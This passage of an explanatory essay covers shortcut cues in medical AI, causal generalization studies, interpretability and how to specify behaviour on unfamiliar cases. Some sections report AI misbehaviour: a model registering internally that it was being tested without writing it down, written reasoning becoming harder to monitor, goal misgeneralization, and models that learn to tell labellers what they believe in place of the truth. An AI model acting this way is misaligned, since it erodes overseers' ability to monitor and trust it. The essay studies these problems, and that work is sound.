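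Detecting when a cue fits a patient poorly is best treated as a safeguard. It can limit the damage when the cue fails and may let a reasoner work safely with a wider range of patients, but it doesn't make a bad cue good. A simple printed risk score can't flag an unusual patient, but that doesn't make it a brittle shortcut as long as the doctor using it can.

### A prediction that suits the decision

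Schölkopf and colleagues mention the well-known correlation between storks and human births. The number of storks may help to predict a region's birth rate, but even an excellent prediction wouldn't justify importing storks to raise that rate. A politician considering that policy would need to know how changing the number of storks affects births.

The asthma rule has the same defect, with higher stakes. Relying on chest drains or doctors' orders is a milder version. A model that does this would be useful to an administrator counting last month's cases, but not to a doctor looking for untreated ones.

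Of the four criteria, only this one fits all three cases without a forced reading. Veitch and colleagues accept something close to it when they write that whether a dependence is spurious is "a problem-specific judgement" for the analyst. The criterion isn't enough alone, because the model trained at hospital A produces wrong answers to exactly the question that doctors at hospital B are asking.

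### When causal cues do worse

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) ran an unusually broad test of the case for causal cues, using 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had several *domains*, meaning environments such as different groups of people, so they could train a model in some and test it in others. For each task they identified the cues that almost certainly cause the outcome, and a broader set that arguably do. They then compared models limited to either set with models that used every cue.

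The models that used every available cue were best in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, in both familiar and new domains. Their accuracy also didn't fall more in new domains than that of models using fewer cues, although one would expect it to if they had depended on fragile cues. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random selections of cues for each task and found almost none that beat the full set. The few exceptions all came from one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, and they left out the skill being tested, which is plainly a cause of the result.

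This is strong evidence against the advice to use only causes. It is less relevant to diagnosis from symptoms, because symptoms are effects of a disease and Nastl and Hardt's "causal" cues exclude effects of the outcome. In their diabetes task, sex, education and former smoking counted as causes, while high blood pressure and heart disease counted as effects. Five tasks had cues that counted as effects, and adding these to the causes improved accuracy in new domains in all five.

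The causal sets were also often tiny. For predicting death in hospital, the causal set had 5 cues, while the full set had 7,491. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models limited to causes mostly just predicted the more common outcome for everyone. But small size can't be the whole explanation, because the broader set for hospital deaths had 1,445 cues and still had no advantage over the full set.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied after looking at three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many of the supposedly causal cues, such as race in the task of predicting income, had relations to the outcome that changed a great deal between domains. Many non-causal cues hardly changed. They demonstrated the consequence with simulated data:

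$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r} + \text{noise}$$

One model predicted an outcome from its single causal cue, and another also used several non-causal cues. The model that used every cue did better when the non-causal cues were related to the outcome in the test data as they had been in the training data. When that relationship was reversed, the model that used only the causal cue did better.

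The simulation shows convincingly that what matters is whether the relation changes. Machlanski and colleagues' interpretation of the real data is less convincing. They infer that cues whose relation shifted either were not causes or were accompanied by unmeasured causes. That may well be true, but if every unstable cue can be explained this way after the fact, no result could ever count against the theory. Nastl and Hardt themselves say that their findings don't contradict the theory. They object that real data seldom meet its assumptions.

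In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) also propose unmeasured causes as the explanation. If a hidden factor influences both the cues and the outcome, and differs between environments, the stable relations alone don't contain enough information. A non-causal cue can then help by standing in for the hidden factor, as the portable scanner at hospital A does by reflecting how ill the patient is. Reddy and colleagues prove that in such cases a model needs to learn relations specific to each environment. A model that had learned how each hospital used its scanners could rely on the scanner at A and ignore it at B, as a doctor who had worked at both would.

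### Whether the tests were hard enough

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular benchmarks lack the shifts in data that would lower the accuracy of models relying on a shortcut. On those benchmarks, models that do better on familiar data also tend to do better on new data, which makes harmful shortcuts look rare.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found that averaging produces part of this pattern. Within widely used test sets, they identified groups of cases on which the models that did better on familiar data did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. Because they used software to search for such groups, the groups' size doesn't show how often a group chosen in advance would behave the same way. But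 collapsed lungs without a drain are a real group of this kind, also hidden by a good average.

Causal cues can do much better when researchers create the shift themselves. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that constructs cues from raw data using an estimated causal diagram. Under artificial shifts, its performance dropped only about a quarter to a third as much as that of the best systems guided by correlation alone. Those shifts were designed to leave the causal mechanisms intact, and the theory predicts that causal cues will do better under that condition. On survey data, the system also kept 91% to 95% of its performance when it moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. The causal diagram guided the choice of cues but did not limit it to causes, so this result is compatible with Nastl and Hardt's.

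A medical example is weaker evidence. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) reports that a model using only direct causes, trained on patients aged 75 or under, predicted outcomes for older patients with high accuracy. But both groups came from the same databases, so their doctors presumably shared most of their habits.

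Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why invariant cues so often do worse in practice. Researchers usually can't tell from the available environments which cues are invariant, and even when they can, those cues may not predict much. In their own analysis of linear models, Kostin and colleagues find that causal knowledge helps when the shift is large, and that a small number of cases from the new setting can be enough to identify which cues to keep.

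In the scanner example, the model predicts about 14 cases of pneumonia among the first 20 patients scanned with the portable machine at hospital B, but about 6 are found. Chance would almost never produce such a gap. If the scanner's likelihood ratio had fallen only from 6 to 5, the correct probability would be 68% instead of 72%. That error would matter much less, but detecting it would take several hundred patients. Kostin and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off, in which the number of local cases needed grows as the harm from choosing the wrong cues shrinks.

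### No number of hospitals is enough

A cue that has worked in ten hospitals may fail in the eleventh. Peters and colleagues note that several sets of cues can pass the same test of invariance, and that if the environments are all alike, the test may not rule out any set of cues. Adding hospitals helps only if they differ in the respect that matters; data from 78 hospitals, for example, didn't show that the asthma rule was unreliable.

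Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied a simplified version of the problem to work out how many environments are needed by a training method that looks for invariant cues automatically. They assumed unlimited data from each environment. In the linear case, the method succeeded if there were more environments than independent ways for the unstable cues to vary. With fewer, it relied on unstable cues. For more complicated relations, the training environments had to roughly cover the range the model would later meet. If an unstable relation reversed outside that range, accuracy could fall almost to zero.

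Many features of an X-ray might vary between hospitals, and a study rarely includes more than a handful of hospitals. Data from so few hospitals can't prove that a cue is stable everywhere. The same limit applies to physicians, whose experience usually comes from even fewer places.

A diagnostic rule doesn't have to work everywhere. Bell and Wang observe that researchers who criticize a correlation for not generalizing rarely specify where it should have generalized. They argue that no rule can hold under every possible distribution, so demanding complete generality would make every correlation spurious. Causal relations can be local too. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee but did much less in California. A hospital can reasonably ask for evidence that covers the settings where it intends to use the rule, including the ways those settings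 are likely to change.

### Kind or degree

The cases support the second and fourth criteria most strongly. A sound cue keeps its relation to the disease across the intended range of use, and the prediction based on it answers the question the decision depends on. Causal knowledge helps people judge in advance whether both conditions hold, especially where they have no data. If they judge wrongly, being able to notice a poor fit reduces the harm.

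Soundness is a matter of degree under the second criterion, with no natural boundary between a sound cue and a brittle one. A scanner whose likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 5 at the next hospital is a slightly worse cue than the lung shadow, and one whose ratio falls to 1 is useless there. Where a cue is used matters as much as the cue itself, since the same scanner is sound at hospital A as long as the staff keep their habits. Physicians' scripts can be judged on the same scale. They are probably reliable in a wider range of settings than the early X-ray models were, but researchers can measure the difference and a better model could close it.

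The fourth criterion can mark a difference in kind. A model could perfectly predict how many patients with asthma die under the usual care in every hospital and still contain no estimate of how many would die at home.

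## What to demand before saying that a system understands

Researchers can judge whether a single cue is sound or brittle, but people attribute understanding to a whole doctor or machine, and they disagree about when a machine qualifies. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% of whom said that a model trained only on text could someday understand language "in some non-trivial sense".

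People disagree partly about what the word "understands" requires. Some think reliable performance is enough. Others also demand a grasp of why things happen, or the right kind of internal structure. Still others insist only that the standard, whatever it is, be the same for people and machines.

### Reliable performance

Norman advised examiners to judge doctors by their results on many short problems, because doctors can reach a correct diagnosis by recognizing a pattern, testing a hypothesis or weighing probabilities. Examiners can't tell from the answer which method a doctor used, and no single method is best. The same argument applies to a machine. Doctors already accept drugs because of their results. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before pharmacologists discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain.

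Content specificity determines how many problems a test needs. If results on any two cases have a correlation of $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula from test theory gives the expected correlation between two tests of $n$ cases each:

$$R = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

A test needs 16 cases to reach a correlation of 0.8 if $r = 0.2$, the middle of Norman's range, and 36 cases if $r = 0.1$.

That is a manageable number, but the formula holds only if future cases come from the same pool as the test cases. Most images of collapsed lungs in the NIH collection show patients who already had a chest drain. Testing the network on another thousand such images would have made its score more precise, but would not have measured its performance on untreated patients. Similarly, the asthma model could have passed any number of tests on patients receiving the usual care.

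A defender of this position can correctly reply that the testers should have sampled more widely. But somebody has to think of testing patients without drains, which is easier if they know why the drains are there.

Average accuracy also does little to help a doctor when the system's answer for a particular patient differs from their own. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, argues that accuracy scores show little about how a model reaches its answers, and that seeing its reasons would help clinicians resolve such disagreements, though this depends on the reasons being reliable.

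### Knowing why

Many philosophers hold that understanding is more than knowing a lot of facts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that philosophers widely agree that understanding involves seeing how the facts are connected, often through causes or general laws. The paper cites Alison Hills and Henk de Regt for the idea that understanding lets people cope with new circumstances and work out what would happen if things were different.

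For example, knowing only that pneumonia patients with asthma die less often is enough to predict deaths, but not to recognize the danger of sending these patients home.

The kidney specialists drew on their knowledge of physiology for very hard cases, which gives this position some support. That is a reason to ask whether a system can explain a disease when a case calls for it, but not to require it to derive every diagnosis from physiology, since experts don't do that themselves.

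The demand can also be too strict. A physician who recognizes migraine reliably and treats it well may have forgotten how the trigeminovascular system works. This doctor still seems to understand how to recognize and treat migraine, but not why it happens.

It is hard to test whether a person or a machine understands why something happens, because either can memorize an explanation. A better approach is to ask what would happen in different circumstances. For example, an examiner might ask a student who has learned that strokes cause overactive reflexes whether damage to a nerve in the leg would do the same. It would not, because the reflex depends on that nerve. But the answer to this question is also in textbooks, so a good test has to combine facts in ways that no textbook does.

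### The right internal structure

BERT, an early language model, shows why some researchers want to look inside AI systems. It did nearly as well as people on a test that involved choosing which of two statements was consistent with an argument. As Mitchell and Krakauer recount, researchers then found that words such as "not" helped predict the correct statement. When they altered the test to remove such clues, BERT did little better than guessing.

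Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that much larger models can exploit correlations too subtle for any tester to notice. They argue that human understanding rests on compact causal models of the world, and compare it to the progress from Ptolemy's epicycles to Newton's theory of gravity. But they ask whether a vast system of correlations might produce equivalent abilities and, if so, whether it would still make sense to call those correlations shortcuts.

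Beckmann and Queloz look for understanding in a model's internal mechanisms. They distinguish three kinds: having a concept, knowing how concepts are connected in the world, and grasping a principle that unifies many facts. A model has something like a concept if one internal pattern responds to many descriptions of the same thing and affects what the model writes.

Their main example of grasping a principle is a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers on a loop of 113. On this loop 55 + 71 makes 13, because the count returns to 0 after 112. The network first memorized the sums in its training data and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it got nearly all the new sums right. Nanda and colleagues found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles on a circle. To add $a$ and $b$, it scored each possible answer $c$ roughly like this:

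$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

Each $k$ is a different speed of rotation, and the network combined five of them. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. With $k = 1$ alone, the wrong answer 14 would score 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer, 13, so the network needs the faster rotations to tell them apart. This is a general method for adding on the loop, and the network learned it without being given the rule.

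Researchers can also test whether a model uses an internal representation by changing it. They did this with a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. When they altered its internal record of a disc's colour, the model predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board. This is stronger evidence that a model uses a representation than being able to read a patient's sex from an X-ray model's internal representation, which doesn't show that the model uses the information. Researchers could similarly switch on a diagnostic model's representation of fever and see whether its diagnosis changed from migraine to brain abscess.

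Large language models are much less tidy than the network that added numbers. Beckmann and Queloz describe them as a "motley mix" of general principles, memorized text and crude shortcuts, all working at once. One model had a mechanism that correctly recognized valid arguments, but other mechanisms made it less likely to accept ones with absurd premises. They conclude that even broad success can't show which kind of mechanism produced it. They think people deserve more trust because people can override their shortcuts and look for simpler explanations.

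That comparison overestimates people. The residents who were thinking of the banker probably couldn't notice their shortcut, and a second look at difficult cases barely improved physicians' accuracy.

Looking inside a system can produce false findings too. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which didn't correct for testing many parts of the brain at once, found activity related to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular methods for analysing neural networks produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. One precaution is to run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network.

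Nobody has yet fully explained how a large language model works. Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued that goal but now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has been more manageable. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith) describes a similar change in priorities at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

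Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of adjustable numbers. If that is right, knowing what each neuron responds to still wouldn't by itself explain why a model diagnosed scurvy.

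For now, looking inside a model can support specific claims, such as that it represents the Othello board and uses that representation. If we require a full account of how a system works before saying that it understands, we can't yet decide the question for any large model. We couldn't decide it for a doctor either, because brains are harder to inspect than neural networks.

### One standard for people and machines

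People and machines sometimes fail at things they can do. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* examines when a machine's strange mistakes reveal a deep difference from people and when they are only superficial. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define *performance* as how well behaviour meets a standard of success, and *competence* as the capacity to meet it under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or fail despite being competent because of nerves.

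Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers often suspect language models of passing a test without the ability it is meant to measure, but rarely consider that a model may have the ability and still fail. For example, the network that learned to add had already formed its general method while memorized answers were still making it fail on new sums.

Unequal test conditions can also hide competence. In one study that Millière and Rathkopf describe, people beat language models at complicated grammar, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher gave the models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better. Some of the medical studies have similar problems. Rao and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes where they could, and some of the physicians in Microsoft's study had no reference works.

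The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word *anthropofabulation* for judging animals or machines against an inflated idea of human ability. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that this bias threatens comparisons between people and neural networks. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how it could affect grammar tests, where researchers might demand near-perfect scores from a model while excusing people's mistakes as lapses. Researchers could make the same error with the exam questions that include "None of the other answers", because no doctors took them. Doctors who took Kim and colleagues' misleading questions often fell for the familiar pattern themselves.

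Millière and Rathkopf also object to denying a machine competence just because its method differs from a person's. A network that adds by rotating around a circle doesn't add the way children learn to, but its method works on sums that were not in its training data. They consider human abilities a good place to start looking, but say machines need not share every feature of them. This is their answer to the objection that human thought should be the yardstick because it is the only undisputed example of thinking with language.

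This position is persuasive about fairness, but it doesn't settle what the common standard should be or whether the same test provides the same evidence about people and machines.

### Why tests made for people may not transfer

A short exam can show that a person understands something because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get almost every haiku wrong in the same way. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turn this observation into a definition. Let $f$ be an interpretation of a concept, which sorts every relevant example into right or wrong, and let $f^*$ be the correct one. A set of questions $S$ is a *keystone* if, for every interpretation $f$ that a person might hold,

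$$f(x) = f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x \in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = f^*$$

A person who answers all of these questions correctly must have the concept right, but a model could still have it wrong, because it may misunderstand the concept in ways that people don't. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, treating a correct definition as the initial test of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still misclassified a little over a quarter of examples. They also failed 40% of the time at both producing and editing examples. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that they didn't.

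By these figures, a correct definition was very weak evidence that those models could produce a correct example of the concept. Suppose they never produced a correct example of a concept they had defined wrongly, which would make definitions as informative as possible. A correct definition would still have been only about 1.15 times as common when they succeeded at the example as when they failed. This likelihood ratio is presumably much higher for people, which is why teachers ask for definitions.

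The study is less convincing about how far machines differ from people, because the researchers didn't give the tasks to a human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the same mistakes. That is believable for the rhyme, but some of the psychology tasks involved judging whether Reddit posts showed particular biases, and people who can define a bias might well disagree about whether a post shows it. Doctors, too, can know what a false-positive rate is and still misjudge what a positive test for a rare disease means.

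Some failures may also reflect the kind of obstacle Millière and Rathkopf describe. Rhyme depends on sound, which a model trained on text has to infer largely from spelling. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates don't apply to current models.

Because giving a correct definition may seem too easy a test of understanding, Mancoridis and colleagues also required correct answers to several classification questions. Models that met this requirement did only modestly better on later questions. In another test, models graded their own answers, some deliberately wrong, and about 31% of the grades were wrong. The models were inconsistent, but people are too, and the test again had no human comparison.

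The main argument still holds despite these objections, because it requires only that human and machine misunderstandings differ in some way. Kim and colleagues' questions provide independent evidence that they do, since DeepSeek-R1 reliably gave correct answers to some of the questions that most doctors got wrong.

The same standard can apply to doctors and machines even if the evidence needed to show they meet it differs. If both have to recognize appendicitis in children, a doctor's exam score supports many assumptions about what else that doctor can do, but testers have to check more of those assumptions separately for a machine.

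### Stated reasons

Asking doctors or models why they chose a diagnosis may not reveal how they reached it. Patel and Groen claimed from such explanations that successful diagnosticians reason forward from findings to disease, while less successful ones start with a disease and look for support. Norman reports that Eva and colleagues later found this pattern was probably a by-product of how the researchers had collected the explanations, partly by questioning people afterwards. Someone who already knows the answer can easily arrange the findings so that they lead straight to it. In an experiment with ECGs, students did best when they combined both directions, starting with possible diagnoses.

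A model's explanation can also differ from how it reached its answer. According to Beckmann and Queloz, when Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the size of the sum while others work out its last digit. A model asked how it got 95 could still describe carrying the one, because textbooks explain addition that way.

Two results suggest that the reasoning many models now write out before they answer is becoming a less complete record of how they reach their answers, which weakens the case for trusting it more than an explanation given afterwards. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Neither result measures how often a diagnosis comes with misleading reasons.

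Researchers have translated a model's internal activity into text and found specific things missing from what it wrote. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two networks. One describes the internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. When the researchers applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases in which the model internally registered that it was being tested but didn't write this down. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, but these can still be inaccurate, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

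A stated reason can still be useful as a claim to check. If a model cites bleeding gums as evidence of scurvy, a doctor can examine the gums and look up whether scurvy makes them bleed. This tests whether the reason is good, even if it played no part in the model's choice.

Researchers can test whether the reason did play a part by changing the record. If they remove the bleeding gums and the diagnosis stays the same, the result is ambiguous, because the other findings may have been enough. But if the diagnosis changes when they alter only the patient's occupation, and the explanation never mentioned occupation, then it left out something that affected the diagnosis. Hatala and colleagues detected the banker's influence in much the same way, without relying on the residents' own explanations.

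### Where the positions agree and divide

All four positions can accept that anyone who claims a system understands should specify what it is supposed to understand. For example, a claim that a system understands migraine might cover recognizing it in adults but not in children, or choosing a treatment but not explaining the pain. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a framework that users can adapt by choosing different questions, answers and explanations.

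People who disagree about what understanding is can all accept tests that change one fact in a case at a time. Someone who cares only about performance gets a wider sample of cases. Someone who cares whether the system can say what would happen if things were different gets a test of that, and someone who cares about its internal structure gets indirect evidence of it. Someone who wants one standard for doctors and AI systems will add that doctors should take the same tests with the same aids.

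People can disagree about whether a system understands even when it passes the tests. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that produces intelligent replies by looking them up in an enormous table. If performance is enough for understanding, this machine understands, but most people who care about internal structure would say that it doesn't. No hospital will ever have to judge such a machine, because the table would be too large to build. A table for just 36 yes-or-no findings would need $2^{36}$ entries, or about 69 billion, and a patient's record contains far more than 36 items.

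The Leeds program is a more realistic test of the four positions. With 36 yes-or-no findings and seven conditions, its method needs only 252 probabilities and seven base rates to cover all 69 billion combinations of findings. It diagnosed patients at Leeds more accurately than the senior surgeons did, so someone who cares only about performance could say it understood abdominal pain there. It couldn't explain any of the diseases, and its structure was compact but didn't represent causes. Someone who wants a single standard for people and machines would ask whether a surgeon who only added up points understood the patients any better.

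When a system has been tested on patients like the ones it will see, we already know how well it does, and it makes little difference whether we call its success understanding. The word matters more for patients unlike those tested, because people who say that a system understands appendicitis usually expect it to handle unfamiliar cases too. A good test record is evidence only about the kinds of patients in the sample, which is the best reason to ask for evidence of causal knowledge as well.

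## How to state what an AI system should do on unfamiliar cases

Developers and hospitals can decide what they want from a system without agreeing on what "understanding" means. They can write a *generalization target*, which states in advance how the system should respond to cases unlike its training cases. They need one because the training data usually fit many rules, and those rules give different answers for unfamiliar patients.

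### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on new cases from the training population. To test for this, they trained the same kind of model on the same data several times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting values. The resulting models scored about the same on new cases like those in training but differed on *stress tests*, inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. This happened in every application they studied, including medical imaging and predictions from health records.

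With underspecification, a model can get the best possible score without the bad cue. Shape alone and position alone each sort the training pictures of stars and moons perfectly, so accidents of training can decide which one a network uses. A different problem arises when a misleading cue is useful. Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a mole they think is cancerous, and one skin-cancer model relied strongly on the ink. The ink reflects the doctor's examination, which may have revealed things the image doesn't show, so a model has to use the ink to get the best possible score on such images. Every copy will therefore tend to fail in the same way on unmarked skin.

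If some copies pass a stress test and others fail, a developer can keep one that passes, and D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest that this need not reduce accuracy on familiar cases. If every copy relies on ink, the developer has to collect unmarked images or accept a lower score on the marked ones.

### A capable system with the wrong goal

A system can also keep its skill in a new setting and use it for the wrong purpose. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) studied programs trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program so that its actions earn more reward. One program was rewarded for reaching a coin in a video game, and during training the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still got past the obstacles but often ignored the coin and ran to the end.

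Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. It can happen when a proxy (here, the end of the level) coincides with the intended goal in training but not later, as *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) explains. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), drawing on work by Shah and colleagues, contrasts this with *capability misgeneralization*, in which the system becomes incompetent. Making a system more capable should help with incompetence, but it can also make the system better at reaching the wrong goal.

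A diagnostic system might be trained to choose tests, with a reward for each correct diagnosis. If every training patient has a disease, as in the *New England Journal* cases, the system earns the same rewards whether it learns to find the disease or to find out whether there is one. In general practice, a system that had learned to find a disease might keep ordering tests for healthy people until something looked abnormal. Better skill at choosing tests would only help it find more abnormalities.

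The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described a related problem, the difference between reporting what is true and reporting what a human would believe. Suppose radiologists label the training images for a pneumonia model. The model could learn to detect pneumonia or to predict what the radiologists would say, and both give the same answer whenever the radiologists are right. But if 5% of the labels are wrong, a model that always diagnosed correctly would match only 95% of them, while a perfect imitator would match them all, so training favours imitation. Testing the model on more labels from the same radiologists would also favour the imitator. To tell the two apart, researchers need diagnoses confirmed another way, for example by a CT scan, which shows the lungs in more detail.

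### What a target should contain

A target has five parts. The first is the decision the prediction will inform, because a prediction that suits one decision can be dangerous for another, as with the asthma model. The target also names the environments and kinds of change it covers.

Third, the target specifies which changes should affect the system's answer and which should not. The letter in the corner of an X-ray should make no difference, but the base rate should. For example, if a lung shadow has a likelihood ratio of 6 for pneumonia, the probability of pneumonia given that shadow is 76% at Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate in Zech and colleagues' data, and 7% at the NIH's. Requiring the same output at every hospital would therefore guarantee a wrong answer in at least one of them. A better requirement is that the model's response to the image stays the same across hospitals, and the local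 base rate is applied separately using Bayes' theorem.

The remaining parts are how much error users will tolerate, either on average or in the worst environment, and when the system should defer to a doctor.

### Average and worst-case error

Let $R_e(f)$ be the average error of model $f$ in environment $e$, and let $E$ be the set of environments that the target covers. A developer who cares most about the worst environment looks for the model that achieves

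$$\min_{f}\;\max_{e \in E}\; R_e(f)$$

In words, find the environment where each model does worst, then choose the model whose worst result is least bad.

The made-up hospitals A and B show how this can change the choice. The lung shadow predicts pneumonia equally well at both, but the portable scanner predicts it well only at A. The table compares three models trained at A. Error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise.

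| Cues used | Error at A | Error at B | Average of A and B | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.151 |
| Scanner | 0.151 | 0.269 | 0.210 | 0.269 |
| Both | 0.118 | 0.191 | 0.154 | 0.191 |

Someone with data only from hospital A would choose the model that uses both cues, while someone applying the worst-case rule would choose the shadow model. The average error depends on the share of patients at each hospital. If 90% go to hospital A, the model that uses both cues has an average error of 0.125, compared with 0.151 for the shadow model. But patients at hospital B would then get worse predictions so that patients at hospital A could get better ones, and we can't use a formula to decide whether that is acceptable.

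The formula also doesn't specify which environments belong in $E$ or how to measure error. If hospital B isn't in $E$, the worst-case rule gives the same answer as ordinary training at A. Squared error gives a missed pneumonia and a false alarm the same penalty, although one may do much more harm.

Difficult environments cause another problem. Suppose a third hospital has such blurred images that every model has an error of 0.20 there. The shadow model and the model with both cues now have the same worst case, so the rule can no longer choose between them. One remedy is to measure *regret*, the amount by which a model falls short of the best possible model for each environment:

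$$\max_{e \in E}\left[R_e(f) - \min_{g} R_e(g)\right]$$

The blurred hospital then doesn't affect the comparison, because no model could do better there. The shadow model still does slightly better, with a largest regret of 0.033, at hospital A, compared with 0.039, at hospital B, for the model with both cues.

### A target for a pneumonia model

The table gives an example of the five parts for a model that helps an emergency department decide which chest X-rays a radiologist should read first. The numbers are illustrative, and a hospital would have to base its own on how much harm a delay would cause.

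| Part | Target |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which adults' X-rays to read first. The model estimates the probability that the patient has pneumonia at the time of the X-ray, as a CT scan or later follow-up would confirm it. |
| Environments and changes | Emergency departments with listed scanners, fixed or portable, and pneumonia rates of 1% to 35%. Children and new lung diseases are not covered. |
| Fixed and moving answers | Changing the metal letter, image border or scanner should not change the answer. Changing the local pneumonia rate should, by Bayes' theorem, and so should adding or removing a shadow in the lung. |
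| Tolerated error | At every hospital, and for each type of scanner, the model puts no more than 10% of pneumonia patients in the slow queue. Stated probabilities are within 5 percentage points of observed frequencies. |
| Deferral | The model gives no score for an unlisted scanner or an unreadable image, and a person sets the priority. It defers on at most 5% of patients. |

If the hospital later wanted to use the same scores to decide who could go home, it would need a new target, even if the model and the patients stayed the same.

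A limit on how many cases a model can defer to doctors prevents it from meeting its error target by avoiding hard cases. Suppose a model misdiagnoses 100 of 1,000 patients, including 60 of the 200 it is least confident about. If it defers on those 200, its error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but doctors must diagnose 200 difficult cases without its help.

Testers can check the fixed answers by swapping letters between images, as DeGrave and colleagues did. Checking the error limit takes more work. To be 95% confident that the model misses fewer than 10% of pneumonia cases at one hospital, testers would need to see 29 such cases without a miss, because $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05. If 1% of the hospital's patients have pneumonia, finding 29 cases would take about 2,900 X-rays. A worst-case promise therefore takes many X-rays to verify, especially where the disease is rare.

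### Training for stability

Ordinary training minimizes the average error over the training cases. Researchers have tried to replace it with methods designed specifically to work in new environments.

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) defines *invariant risk minimization* as finding a representation of the cases for which the same decision rule is best in every training environment. With data from hospitals A and B, a representation containing only the shadow would qualify, but one that included the scanner would not, because the best rule would use the scanner at A but not at B.

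The method has often worked less well than hoped. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show that its practical version can miss the stable relation even in very simple problems, and then do worse than ordinary training in new environments. They also found it extremely sensitive to chance differences in the sample. Rosenfeld and colleagues had already shown that the method can need more environments than most medical studies include.

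*Worst-group training* applies the worst-case formula to groups within the training data, such as collapsed lungs with and without a drain. Someone has to identify the groups first, and nobody had labelled the drains until a radiologist noticed them. A large network can also memorize its training images, which brings the training error close to zero in every group and leaves the method little to improve.

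*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods, including these two, on seven collections of data from several environments. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best results on all seven. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also point out that every method has settings, which are difficult to choose when the new environment is unknown. If developers choose the settings that work best on familiar cases, they may favour a shortcut again. If they use cases from the new environment, they are no longer testing the method on something unfamiliar. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method as incomplete unless it comes with a way to choose its settings.

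This is good evidence against assuming that a special training method will produce a sound model. It is weaker evidence that such methods can never help, because popular benchmarks may not include the data shifts that cause models relying on shortcuts to fail.

A more recent result is encouraging but limited to small simulated worlds. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a program with the wrong goal can come close to the highest possible average reward, but not to the smallest possible worst-case regret. In the coin game, for example, if the coin is somewhere unusual in only 1 level in 1,000, a program that ignores it there loses at most 0.1% of its average reward. Worst-case regret counts the whole loss in that one level.

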